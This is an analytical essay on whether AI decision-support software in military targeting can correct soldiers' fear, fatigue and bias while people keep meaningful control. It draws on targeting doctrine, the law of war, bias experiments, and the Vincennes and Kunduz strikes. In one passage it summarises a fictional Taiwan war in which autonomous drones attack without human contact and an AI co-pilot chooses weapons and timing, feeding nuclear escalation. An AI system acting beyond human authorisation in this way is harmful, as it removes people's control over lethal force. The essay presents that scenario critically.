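# Can AI decision support correct human failings in combat while people keep meaningful control of weapons?

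## The argument and what it claims

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose what to attack. Decision-support systems do much of this work. This software gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Some soldiers, engineers and scholars hold that the software can make up for the fear, fatigue and bias that distort human judgement in war, and that people keep meaningful control of the weapons because a person still makes the decision. The dispute is over whether both claims can be true together.

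Suppose an officer in an operations room sees a building outlined on a map. Software has labelled it a probable enemy command post and suggested a munition. To do this, it matched mobile-phone locations, drone video and older intelligence reports, far more material than the officer could read before her shift ends. An aircraft is in range, and she can approve or reject the target.

### The software, the weapon and the steps between them

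In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) separate three jobs that such software can do: describing a situation by filtering and flagging information, forecasting what may happen, such as where enemy troops will move, and recommending an action. One system may do any or all of these. The officer's screen combines a description (the label) with two recommendations (to strike, and which munition to use).

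Computerised decision support predates AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that militaries have used such aids for decades, mostly programs with fixed rules that always return the same output for the same input. Their example is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An officer who doubted that figure could redo the sum on paper. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and people often cannot trace how the input led to the output, so an officer who doubts a system's label for a building may be unable to check its reasoning in the same way.

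An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. People make general decisions beforehand, such as what types of target to attack or the area and duration of the mission, and the weapon's sensors then pick out specific targets that fit. Such a weapon need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. With decision support, the user decides on each specific target. If the software mistakes a family home for a command post, harm follows only if someone believes the output and acts on it, whereas the same mistake in an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack.

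How people set up and use a system can matter more here than what the system is. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. They also warn that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends, even though the operator still presses the button.

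Her decision also comes late in a longer process, the targeting cycle: the sequence of steps by which armed forces find, check, approve, attack and assess a target. Doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose suitable means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission, which includes finding the listed person or object and attacking it.
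4. Staff assess the result.

The phases overlap and loop back in practice. American joint doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), also has a faster sequence for "dynamic targeting", with the steps find, fix, track, target and engage.

Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase. Decision support can enter all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting overall goals is still more an aspiration than a practice. It probably matters most in the second phase, in target nomination, which means proposing a person or object for approval as a target. Software can nominate a man because his daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. By the time a nomination reaches the officer, earlier choices about data, thresholds and priorities have determined what she sees. She can reject a nominated building, but she can't review the buildings the software didn't nominate or easily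 learn why it ranked this one first.

The word "target" on the screen also does not settle whether she may attack. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, applies the word to any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal means to create an effect. The United States entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. Both definitions are for planning and do not determine whether an attack is lawful.

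### The rules the officer has to apply

She must meet three requirements under the law of war. Distinction requires her to attack only military targets, so she must check whether the building is a command post. Proportionality requires her to weigh the civilian harm she expects against the military advantage. Precaution requires her to take feasible care beforehand, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

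These rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A diplomatic conference adopted it on 8 June 1977, and it came into force on 7 December 1978, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 51, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, treats an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian loss "would be excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The protocol had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed without ratifying, and Israel never signed. Those states must still observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, because the three rules are also customary law.

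Software can help with each question, for example by comparing images of the building over several weeks or estimating how many people sleep there. Judging whether the harm would be "excessive" is harder, because no quantity in the data corresponds to that word and someone has to decide how many deaths a command post is worth. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools, within limits, and that legal responsibility cannot pass from people to a machine. They consider it unsettled how far an officer may rely on a probabilistic recommendation when she makes these judgements. It is also unclear whether states must put decision-support software through the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons. The ICRC thinks they must if the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

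### The combined claim

The thesis is that AI decision support corrects human failings in combat while people keep meaningful control of weapons. This combined claim depends on five premises.

1. Human judgement in combat is systematically distorted.
2. Decision support reduces those distortions.
3. A person who can approve or reject the recommendation keeps meaningful control.
4. Both of these benefits hold at the speed and volume of real operations.
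5. Both hold amid the novelty and deception of war.

The first two premises make up the promise of correction. The word "systematically" matters in premise 1 because random errors would average out over many decisions, whereas fear or prejudice pushes decisions in one direction, which software might in principle counteract. Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Even if people judge badly, a given program may not judge better, and people may not judge better when they use it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for this reason, since it assumes the benefit. The evidence can be thin even for simple tools. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre examines "vision AI", which detects, tracks and labels items on a screen, much as in the officer's case. It finds little empirical evidence for the assumption that these labels reduce error and improve ethical decisions.

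Premise 3 supports the other half of the argument, that people keep meaningful control. Control is meaningful here when a person has the understanding, time and means to judge an attack and stop it, so that approval is more than a formality. A reject button provides the means, but premise 3 is true only if the officer also has the understanding and time. Premises 4 and 5 extend both halves of the argument from the test range, where she has ten minutes to assess one building, to a war in which she may have eighty buildings to assess and an enemy who has learned what the software looks for.

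Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. If fear and fatigue distort the officer's judgement, they distort her judgement of the recommendation too. She could avoid spoiling good advice by approving everything, but then she would control nothing. If she reworks every case from the beginning and trusts only herself, she has control, but fear and fatigue distort her decisions as before. So the combined claim holds only if she overrules the software mostly where it is wrong.

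A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let $m$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those wrong ones that the officer catches, and $f$ the share of sound ones that she mistakenly rejects. The share of cases that end in a mistake is then

$$m(1-c) + (1-m)f.$$

Her veto lowers the total below the software's own error rate $m$ only if $mc > (1-m)f$. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in ten is wrong, she catches half of those, and she rejects one sound recommendation in ten. The total is then 5% plus 9%, or 14%, which is worse than the 10% she would get by approving everything. The promise of correction holds only if the total is also below the error rate of officers who work without the software.

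Both kinds of mistake count equally in the sum, but they aren't equally serious. Rejecting a real command post gives up a military advantage, while approving a false one may kill the people who live there. If we count only wrongful attacks, the same officer has halved them, from 10% of recommendations to 5%. People who disagree about whether a human check "works" may be counting different errors.

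### Johnson's objections

The best-known statement of the combined claim comes from an opponent, James Johnson, a scholar of politics at the University of Aberdeen. In *The AI Commander Problem*, which the *Journal of Military Ethics* put online in February 2023, Johnson (2023) argues against the idea that the "rational" efficiency of AI can remedy people's psychological and biological fallibility in combat while "meaningful" human control survives. Rational efficiency here means the promised gain in speed, accuracy, consistency and coverage from letting algorithms do part of the reasoning. Johnson calls the assumption Panglossian, after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who insists that all is for the best. He states the view in a sentence and does not number any premises; the five above are those that must hold for it to be true. Because a critic framed the claim, it may be bolder than most of its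 defenders would accept.

He objects that the assumption neglects three things. One is the psychology of people working with machines, which bears on premises 2 and 3. In his own summary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he writes that people tend to anthropomorphise machines and may let the technology stand in for their own cross-checking and search for information. They may also credit the newest military technology with moral virtues it has not earned, or want to use a capability because they have spent time and money on it. (He calls this last tendency the Einstellung effect, a term that psychologists normally keep for clinging to a familiar method; sunk-cost thinking seems the closer label.)

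Another is the speed of future AI-enabled fighting, which threatens premise 4. Johnson (2022) had already discussed this in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, where he defended a human role in command. The last is the complex and chaotic nature of war, which challenges premise 5. Writing for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Johnson grants that human decisions in such conditions are "far from perfect" but holds that experience, emotion and luck give people "a sporting chance". He leaves premise 1 largely unchallenged, but doubts that AI decision support would correct human failings or that people would keep meaningful control while using it.

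From this he concludes that AI will not remain a passive tool that multiplies the force of existing weapons. If armed forces automate the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, he argues, AI becomes a strategic actor in its own right, "either by conscious choice or perhaps inadvertently". He calls this the AI commander problem. He does not make clear whose conscious choice he means, but his argument does not require AI to have aims of its own. The claim is most plausible if he means a human choice to delegate, and if "actor" means only that the system's outputs determine in practice what an armed force does, whoever signs the order.

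Johnson illustrates the problem with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones, low on battery and out of contact with their controllers, autonomously attack an American carrier group. The United States sends a bomber against a naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. An AI co-pilot works from a list of pre-approved targets, chooses weapons and timing, and passes the details to escorting drones that wait for the go-ahead. China interprets the raid as an attack on its nuclear deterrent, strikes American bases in Japan and Guam, and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

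This escalation story is fiction, and it bears only loosely on the combined claim. The drones that attack the carrier are autonomous weapons, with no officer to approve their actions. The co-pilot is closer to decision support, but people in Washington chose to strike the base and people in Beijing misread the strike. An objection to premise 3 would need an example of an officer approving a bad recommendation because software produced it, and the story has none.

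Johnson is also less hostile to human approval than his conclusion suggests. One step he recommends to reduce the problem is for human operators to "oversee and approve" what AI systems decide, which is very nearly premise 3. In *The AI Commander*, a book on what he calls centaur warfighting, Johnson (2024) rejects a simple choice between autonomy and humans but adds that combining the two is no cure-all. (*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) explains a centaur as a team that combines machine precision with human awareness of the situation.) In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2025) addresses decision support directly. He still describes the systems as active participants in decisions, but he now proposes safeguards such as mandatory ways to override them, training, and methods for keeping users' trust in line with what a system deserves. These safeguards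 read more like conditions for accepting the combined claim than reasons to reject it.

### Three answers, and a literature mostly about weapons

Other writers disagree about what to conclude. Some think AI can correct human failings while people keep control. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who rejects a more precise, tightly constrained AI option for a less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm, while Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, would authorise only systems that explain their reasoning clearly. Others expect control to be nominal, including contributors to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, who consider the American military's picture of human decision-making alongside advanced AI unrealistic. A third answer is for people to test and certify a weapon before its use instead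 of supervising each attack. The title of a 2019 article by M. L. Cummings poses this choice: "Meaningful human control or meaningful human certification?" The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) gives a reason to doubt the value of supervision. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that no such soldier exists.

Heller and Cummings wrote about autonomous weapons, as did most people who debated human control in the past decade. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus has drawn attention away from other military uses of AI that may matter more. Much of the older argument still applies to decision support. Evidence on how soldiers judge under fire is relevant whatever equipment they use, and the same three legal rules cover both kinds of system. Blanchard and Bruun add that the decade of debate on autonomous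 weapons produced knowledge about how people work with complex automation and how to trace responsibility afterwards, and that this knowledge can be applied to decision support.

Objections to machines that kill without human judgement apply less well to decision support, because a human formally makes the decision. The worry about autonomous weapons is whether people can foresee, when they activate a weapon, what it will later do. Decision support requires a person to approve the attack, so the worry is how the software has affected her judgement by then. Certification also means something different. A state might learn most of what it needs to know about how an autonomous weapon selects targets by testing it. The same tests on decision-support software would leave out the officer using it, whose habits of trust and doubt help determine which buildings forces attack.

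## What fear, fatigue and bias do to judgement in combat

The combined claim starts from the view that human judgement in war is poor. Heller defends this view most fully in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues for autonomous weapons and ultimately rejects human control of individual attacks, but most of his evidence is about people.

Heller takes up an example from Human Rights Watch, which opposes such weapons. Children are playing with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. The organisation argues that a human soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children are playing. Heller adds details to the scene. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. He has to read the mother's face correctly, see that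 the boys are playing, conclude that they aren't fighters, and lower his weapon before fear makes him shoot. Only the idealised soldier that Heller accuses critics of imagining would do all this reliably.

Soldiers who are able to judge well may still fail to do so under fire. But Heller chose details for his example that make failure likely, so it cannot show how often soldiers fail or in which direction they err. He turns to experiments for evidence on both.

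### Quick thinking and the readiness to shoot

Psychologists often distinguish fast thinking, which is automatic and relies on rules of thumb, from deliberate thinking, which is slow, effortful and follows explicit rules. An officer who sees antennas and guards and immediately thinks "command post" is thinking fast. If she then checks the date of the images and asks who else puts antennas on a roof, she is deliberating. Heller cites an estimate that people make almost 95% of their decisions by thinking fast, and he expects the share to be higher in combat. Rules of thumb save time and are often right, but they also produce biases, the one-sided errors that premise 1 is about.

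Stereotyping is one bias that can affect decisions to shoot. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues had people play a video game in which Black and White men appeared holding guns or harmless objects. Players had to shoot the armed men and spare the others. White players were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was White. When the researchers shortened the time allowed, the bias led to wrong decisions. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that players with a limit of 630 milliseconds shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men, while with 850 milliseconds the bias tends to affect their reaction times instead of causing errors.

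A player may shoot the wrong man because she can't tell a gun from a phone, or because she needs too little evidence before she decides it is a gun. Psychologists measure how much evidence a person demands with a response criterion,

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the share of armed targets she shoots, $F$ is the share of unarmed targets she shoots, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose she shoots 90% of armed White men and 10% of unarmed ones. Her criterion for White men is 0. If she shoots 95% of armed Black men and 20% of unarmed ones, her criterion for them is about −0.4. She distinguishes guns from phones about equally well in both groups, but she is readier to shoot Black men. Correll's team found this pattern, Heller reports: race made no difference to how well people recognised the object, only to how certain they had to be before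 shooting.

Heller describes these players as police officers, but they were students and members of the public. The error matters because officers have training that students lack. Park and Judd, in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, compared officers with community members on the same kind of task. Both groups showed racial bias in how quickly they responded, but only the community members demanded less evidence before shooting Black men. The researchers suggest that training changes the final decision but leaves the quick association in place, and their further experiment training college students supported this. Sadler, Correll and colleagues, in *The World Is Not Black and White*, later found the bias in response times among students and police officers.

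Soldiers show a similar bias with a different stereotype. Fleming, Bandy and Kimble showed American military cadets pictures of White, Black and Middle Eastern men, then brief glimpses of men holding guns or tools. According to Heller, the cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* also reports, though Heller does not, that the cadets fired faster and more accurately when such men were armed, so an army that counted only missed enemies would record the bias as an improvement.

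The effects of bias can be small. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, police officers and civilians made fewer errors (by 0.23 standard deviations) and responded faster (by 0.34) when armed targets were Arab rather than White. A bias of that size would seldom change the outcome of a single decision, but over thousands of decisions it would concentrate mistakes on the same group of people.

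Equipment can also bias perception. Heller describes experiments by Witt and Brockmole in which students identified objects in other people's hands while holding either a gun or a ball. Those holding a gun reported seeing guns more often. A later randomised trial, *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, found the effect again. All these experiments force a choice within about a second, so they apply most directly to a soldier at a checkpoint and less directly to an officer who has ten minutes to study a satellite image.

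### When true information misleads

Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Heller's example is a soldier who once survived an ambush by a man with a rifle under his robes and now expects the same from every man in robes. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, gives a real case from Afghanistan in 2011. American soldiers called in an air attack on girls who were cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers had mistaken the girls for a group of men digging a fighting position, at least one with a weapon across his back.

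The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week. Kovite, a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, thinks they gave this too much weight and that an algorithm using longer-term data would have judged the danger more accurately. The claim about the algorithm is doubtful, because a week of daily attacks is evidence, and if fighting had just moved into the valley, a long-term average would understate the risk. The soldiers' worse mistake was probably letting their expectation change what they saw, so that they mistook sickles for weapons.

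People also neglect base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. Heller borrows a scenario from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which a commander is hunting three enemy officials. According to credible intelligence, three men in tan uniforms are in a white Jeep with a black roof, and a decision-support system indicates that the officials are probably using such a Jeep. Because the commander never asks how common these Jeeps are, he doesn't realise that most cars in the area fit the description. He sends a drone to destroy the Jeep and kills civilians.

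The correct way to use a clue is to multiply the odds one started with by how much better the clue fits the target than it fits everyone else:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{target})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{not target})}.$$

Suppose 100 cars are on the road, one of them carries the officials, and 60 of the other 99 are also white Jeeps with black roofs. A Jeep that matches the description then has a 1 in 61 chance of carrying the officials, even though the intelligence is accurate. Software could show the commander how common such Jeeps are, but in this scenario it gave him only the description, which helped him make his mistake.

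### Officers at their consoles

Two experiments used people whose work resembles that of the officer in the operations room. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot air-defence officers on simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Aircraft appeared one at a time, and their behaviour sometimes gave conflicting signs of whether they were friend or foe. Under certain conditions, the order in which the same information arrived changed how the officers identified an aircraft and how they acted. Heller says that misleading information influenced them more when it came early, a tendency known as anchoring.

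Someone using the formula above would reach the same answer whatever order the clues came in, since multiplication gives the same product either way. In real life the order can itself carry information, for example when an aircraft leaves a safe corridor after a radio challenge. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, thinks the order effect arises because experienced officers reinterpret later clues in light of earlier ones, not because they are simply stubborn. The effect also appeared in two-person teams, so adding a colleague who sees the same clues on screen in the same order may not help much.

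The other experiment, by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath, put naval tactical officers through six 18-minute scenarios. As Heller recounts it, the officers monitored incoming aircraft and judged the threat each posed, using radar emissions, commercial flight lanes and timetables, intercepted speech, replies to radio warnings, and changes in speed and height. The researchers varied this information to bring out particular biases. The officers ignored base rates and did not allow for unreliable sources, and the order of the evidence affected them strongly. They also showed confirmation bias, giving more weight to information that fitted their final conclusion and remembering more of it.

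Experience and training made almost no difference. This may be the most useful result for the combined claim, because an armed force without the software would have to rely on experienced people. However, scenarios designed to expose biases can show that the biases exist, but not how often people make wrong decisions during a normal watch at sea.

Confirmation bias can also affect people working far from danger. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack there from a car of the same make and model as the car that was hit. According to Heller, the general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, because operators had seen people moving about unexpectedly in the compound and disregarded it.

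### Lost sleep, fear and anger

Fatigue is the failing most likely to affect people in an operations room. Heller cites research in which performance on decision-making and short-term memory tasks fell by 25% for each day without sleep. In another study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. He gives no figure for rested cadets, so the 59% may partly reflect obedience rather than lack of sleep. Soldiers were also 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake after spending 49 minutes on a demanding mental task.

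Stress worsens judgement. Researchers put Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, harsh weather, hard exertion and verbal abuse. The men's vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and memory all deteriorated, more than they would have from alcohol intoxication or sedatives. In another study, police officers faced suspects who either held a gun or were surrendering. Making the officers anxious almost doubled their share of wrong responses, to nearly 20%. These results apply less directly to a military officer at a desk, who is not under fire but may be afraid for troops waiting for her decision.

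Anger may affect conduct as well as perception. Heller cites a study in which angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit or kick noncombatants, abuse them verbally and damage property needlessly. The link does not prove that anger caused this behaviour, because a bad tour might produce both. But a causal link is plausible, because laboratory studies have found that anger leads people to ignore new information and take more risks.

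### What training changes, and what people know about their own reasons

Heller thinks training cannot remove these distortions. If it could, armed forces would have less need for software. A review for the US Army concluded that combat rarely leaves time for techniques such as asking soldiers to think of the opposite of what they are about to decide. A Canadian defence review found that teaching people about biases has no consistent effect. Training in statistics works on simple tasks, but few researchers have tested it on complicated ones. Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions helps somewhat. Asking them to suppress their emotions can make those emotions stronger and impair their memory.

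He overstates the case a little. The police officers in Park and Judd's comparison made the same quick associations as everyone else but didn't set a lower bar for shooting Black men. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, links accurate decisions to efficient use of the eyes. In one experiment, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. People can evidently learn where to look, at least in a narrow task they practise often.

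Heller grants that one technique against emotional bias, changing the situation in which people choose, looks promising. A cafeteria does this when it puts healthy food before junk food. He dismisses the technique for war because armed forces do not choose the situations their soldiers meet. That is true of an infantryman on a street but much less true of an officer at a screen, whose service chose the display, the order of the evidence and the length of her shift. Decision-support software also changes the situation in which an officer chooses, so Heller's evidence is compatible with premise 2.

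People also explain their own decisions poorly. Kovite describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words and later named a laundry detergent. Those who had seen "ocean" and "moon" together named Tide about twice as often as the others, but they said they liked the box or that their mother used it. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them why. They noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and the rest of the time they readily explained a choice they had not made.

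Kovite acknowledges that people explain their choices more accurately when an influence is noticeable and seems plausible to them. Choosing detergent is also very different from approving an air strike. Still, critics of military AI often assume that a human decision-maker can give the true reason for her actions when asked. An officer may sincerely say that she approved a strike on a building because of its antennas, when she was actually influenced by an attack the previous week. A record of what she saw and when would be better evidence than her memory of her reasons.

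### Iran Air 655 and the hospital in Kunduz

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The cruiser's crew took the airliner for an attacking fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. About seven minutes after take-off the captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

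Heller first attributes this to confirmation bias, because the captain had tentatively assumed that the aircraft was hostile and disregarded the alternative, although members of his crew raised it more than once. Later in his article he cites it as a case of people trusting a machine too little, since the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing. Both explanations may be right, but the first calls for someone who can make the captain reconsider, and the second may call for a better display. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so people had to compare successive numbers on smaller consoles to see whether an aircraft was rising or falling.

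The captain also had reason to fear waiting, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before and killed 37 sailors. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same airliner and judged that it was no threat. His ship was not in the gun battle. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the mistake came more from the pressure in the captain's control room than from a general inability to recognise an airliner. The incident also counts against a simple version of premise 2, because the crew misjudged the aircraft even though the most advanced naval combat system of its day had correct data.

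An American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, before dawn on 3 October 2015 and killed 42 people. The intended target was a similarly shaped Taliban-held building nearby. Heller repeats an account by the lawyer Peter Margulies in which the attackers took a type of arch on the hospital as confirmation that they had the right building, because it matched one on a Taliban base. Arches are common in the region. If they are as common on other buildings as on Taliban ones, the fraction in the formula above is 1, and seeing an arch should not change the odds.

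Kovite points to a radio exchange before the attack in which one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. His answer assumed what the airman was questioning. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason in a circle like this, or to skip a reassessment when someone asks for one.

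Bias only partly explains the Kunduz strike. The American military's own investigation found that the crew had taken off without a full briefing and that a data link had failed. The coordinates they entered pointed the aircraft's sensors at an open field, so they searched by eye for a building that fitted the description. Just before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had a no-strike list with the hospital on it but did not notice the match. Those staff were well away from the fighting and had both the right information and a procedure for using it, so the strike was not only the error of frightened men in combat.

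The Australian Air Power Development Centre's *Shoot Dont Shoot* (2021), a study of errors of this kind, is dedicated to the people killed in both attacks and to the crews who carried them out. The two attacks don't show how often such errors happen, because investigators rarely open an inquiry when a tired captain correctly holds his fire.

### Killing without anger, and restraint that comes from feeling

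Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, agree with Heller that the biases he lists make it hard for people to comply with the law of war. They deny that opponents of autonomous weapons believe soldiers are good or rational. They argue that the law developed around fallible people who can understand what killing means and take responsibility for it. They also think Heller makes the mistake he complains of, by comparing real people with an ideal machine. He relies on company material for the claim that machines can recognise objects and weapons. One accuracy figure of nearly 95% comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

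This objection shows that premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because evidence about tired soldiers doesn't establish how an image classifier performs in smoke. It doesn't challenge premise 1 itself.

Renic and Schwarz make another argument, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, that does bear on premise 1. They say that the familiar list of human failings (fear, rage, panic) leaves out calm, systematic killing. During the Boer War, British forces cleared the countryside in organised drives and counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American planners under Robert McNamara measured success by the number of enemy dead, which rewarded killing and encouraged soldiers to treat anyone in ordinary peasant clothes as an enemy. Barack Obama later said that the machinery of his own drone programme had become "too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

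The psychologist Herbert Kelman described three conditions that help explain how ordinary people take part in violence. When an authority approves the violence, the person carrying it out no longer feels that the decision is his. Routine breaks the work into small tasks and removes the moments at which he might stop to question it. Labels and categories keep him from seeing the victims as individuals. None of this requires fear, exhaustion or anger, so a well-rested officer working through a list of buildings nominated as targets could meet all three conditions.

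Renic and Schwarz include the Nazi camps among their examples, but they say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide and that systems are not bad in themselves. The laws of war and no-strike lists are systems too, so these examples can't show that more systematic warfare leads to more atrocity. They do show that removing fear and anger leaves some of the worst human failings untouched, and that correcting only emotion and bias would have done little about the body count.

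Other psychologists trust fast judgement more than Heller does. Gary Klein found that fire commanders usually recognised a situation as a familiar type, imagined the obvious response and, if it seemed likely to work, carried it out without comparing options. Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules using a few good clues can do better than elaborate calculation when information is scarce or unreliable. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting bias, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust if events follow regular patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with clear feedback.

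Their conditions fit the military experiments fairly well. A police officer in a shooting simulator learns at once whether the man had a gun, but a naval officer may track aircraft for years without facing a real attack, so she rarely learns whether her sense of threat is accurate. This lack of feedback could explain why experience made so little difference in the six scenarios. It also suggests that premise 1 holds better in some jobs than in others, and that intuition deserves less trust in jobs such as approving targets from a distance, where feedback is late and often disputed.

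Feeling can also restrain soldiers. Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, describes how British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War saw a German soldier enjoying the spring day and decided to scare him away instead of shooting him. Heller objects that the man could then give away their position, as their sergeant complained, and might have gone on to kill prisoners. Heller adds that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, since the attacker thinks he is shooting at an enemy, and that mistakes account for most civilian deaths. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan.

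He separates compassion from accuracy too sharply. Someone who is reluctant to kill has a reason to look again, and the airman at Kunduz who asked about civilians may have been doing that. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, gave sensible technical reasons but also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". Kovite suspects that the feeling decided the matter. If so, Petrov was right for a reason he could not have defended in a report. Such restraint is hard to weigh against the failures because nobody counts the people soldiers chose not to shoot.

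### A lone soldier or a staff

Most of the experiments tested individuals, but armed forces choose many targets through staffs. The officer has analysts, a legal adviser, a no-strike list and a commander above her. A fair test of premise 1 would measure how well this arrangement works without AI.

Heller expects groups to make the problem worse. He cites research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to seek agreement at the expense of good judgement. Groupthink is strongest under outside threat, firm leadership and time pressure, which are common in military life. The Patriot teams and the headquarters at Kunduz are further reasons not to assume that more people means fewer mistakes.

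However, Heller prefers to rely on people who program and activate weapons before a battle, because they have the time, rest and information to deliberate. A staff that spends a week on a planned target has the same advantages. If his reasoning is sound, human judgement is worst in hurried attacks on targets that have just appeared and considerably better in deliberate planning. Premise 1 is then well supported for the soldier at the checkpoint and the captain in a gunfight, but only moderately supported for the staff who draw up target lists, where decision support probably matters most.

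None of these experiments measures how often such a staff attacks the wrong place. Measuring this would require a trial in which complete targeting teams, with their lawyers and lists, worked through cases with known answers, some with the software and some without.

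## What decision support can correct, and what it cannot

A trial comparing complete targeting teams with and without software would also settle much of premise 2. Without one, the evidence that decision support reduces human error comes from tests of separate tasks, such as spotting trucks in drone video or drafting a plan for an air strike. A good result on one task is only weak evidence that software will help with another.

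The promise of "rational efficiency" has four parts. Speed is how soon an answer arrives, and accuracy is how often it is right. Consistency means the same evidence produces the same answer at noon and at four in the morning, whoever is on duty. Coverage is the share of the available material that a person or program examines.

A system can have some of these gains without the others. A program that labels every building with a rooftop antenna as a command post would have speed, consistency and full coverage, but would usually be wrong. Evidence of one gain is therefore not evidence of another, and accuracy matters most to the people in those buildings.

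### From sensor to weapon

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American military uses for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using software to search drone video for objects. The company Palantir now builds it, and its screens look much like the one the officer was using. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works.

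The platform first collects sensor data. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources. The human failing at this stage is limited attention. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, and an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Software extends coverage, but only of what sensors record, so it misses facts such as a family's plan to come home for supper.

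Computer vision is meant to catch what bored or tired people miss, by drawing a yellow box around each possible target. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, describes how five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. In Afghanistan the software later picked out people whom human screeners had not seen. The software doesn't get tired, but the people who label its training images do, and it can learn their mistakes. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

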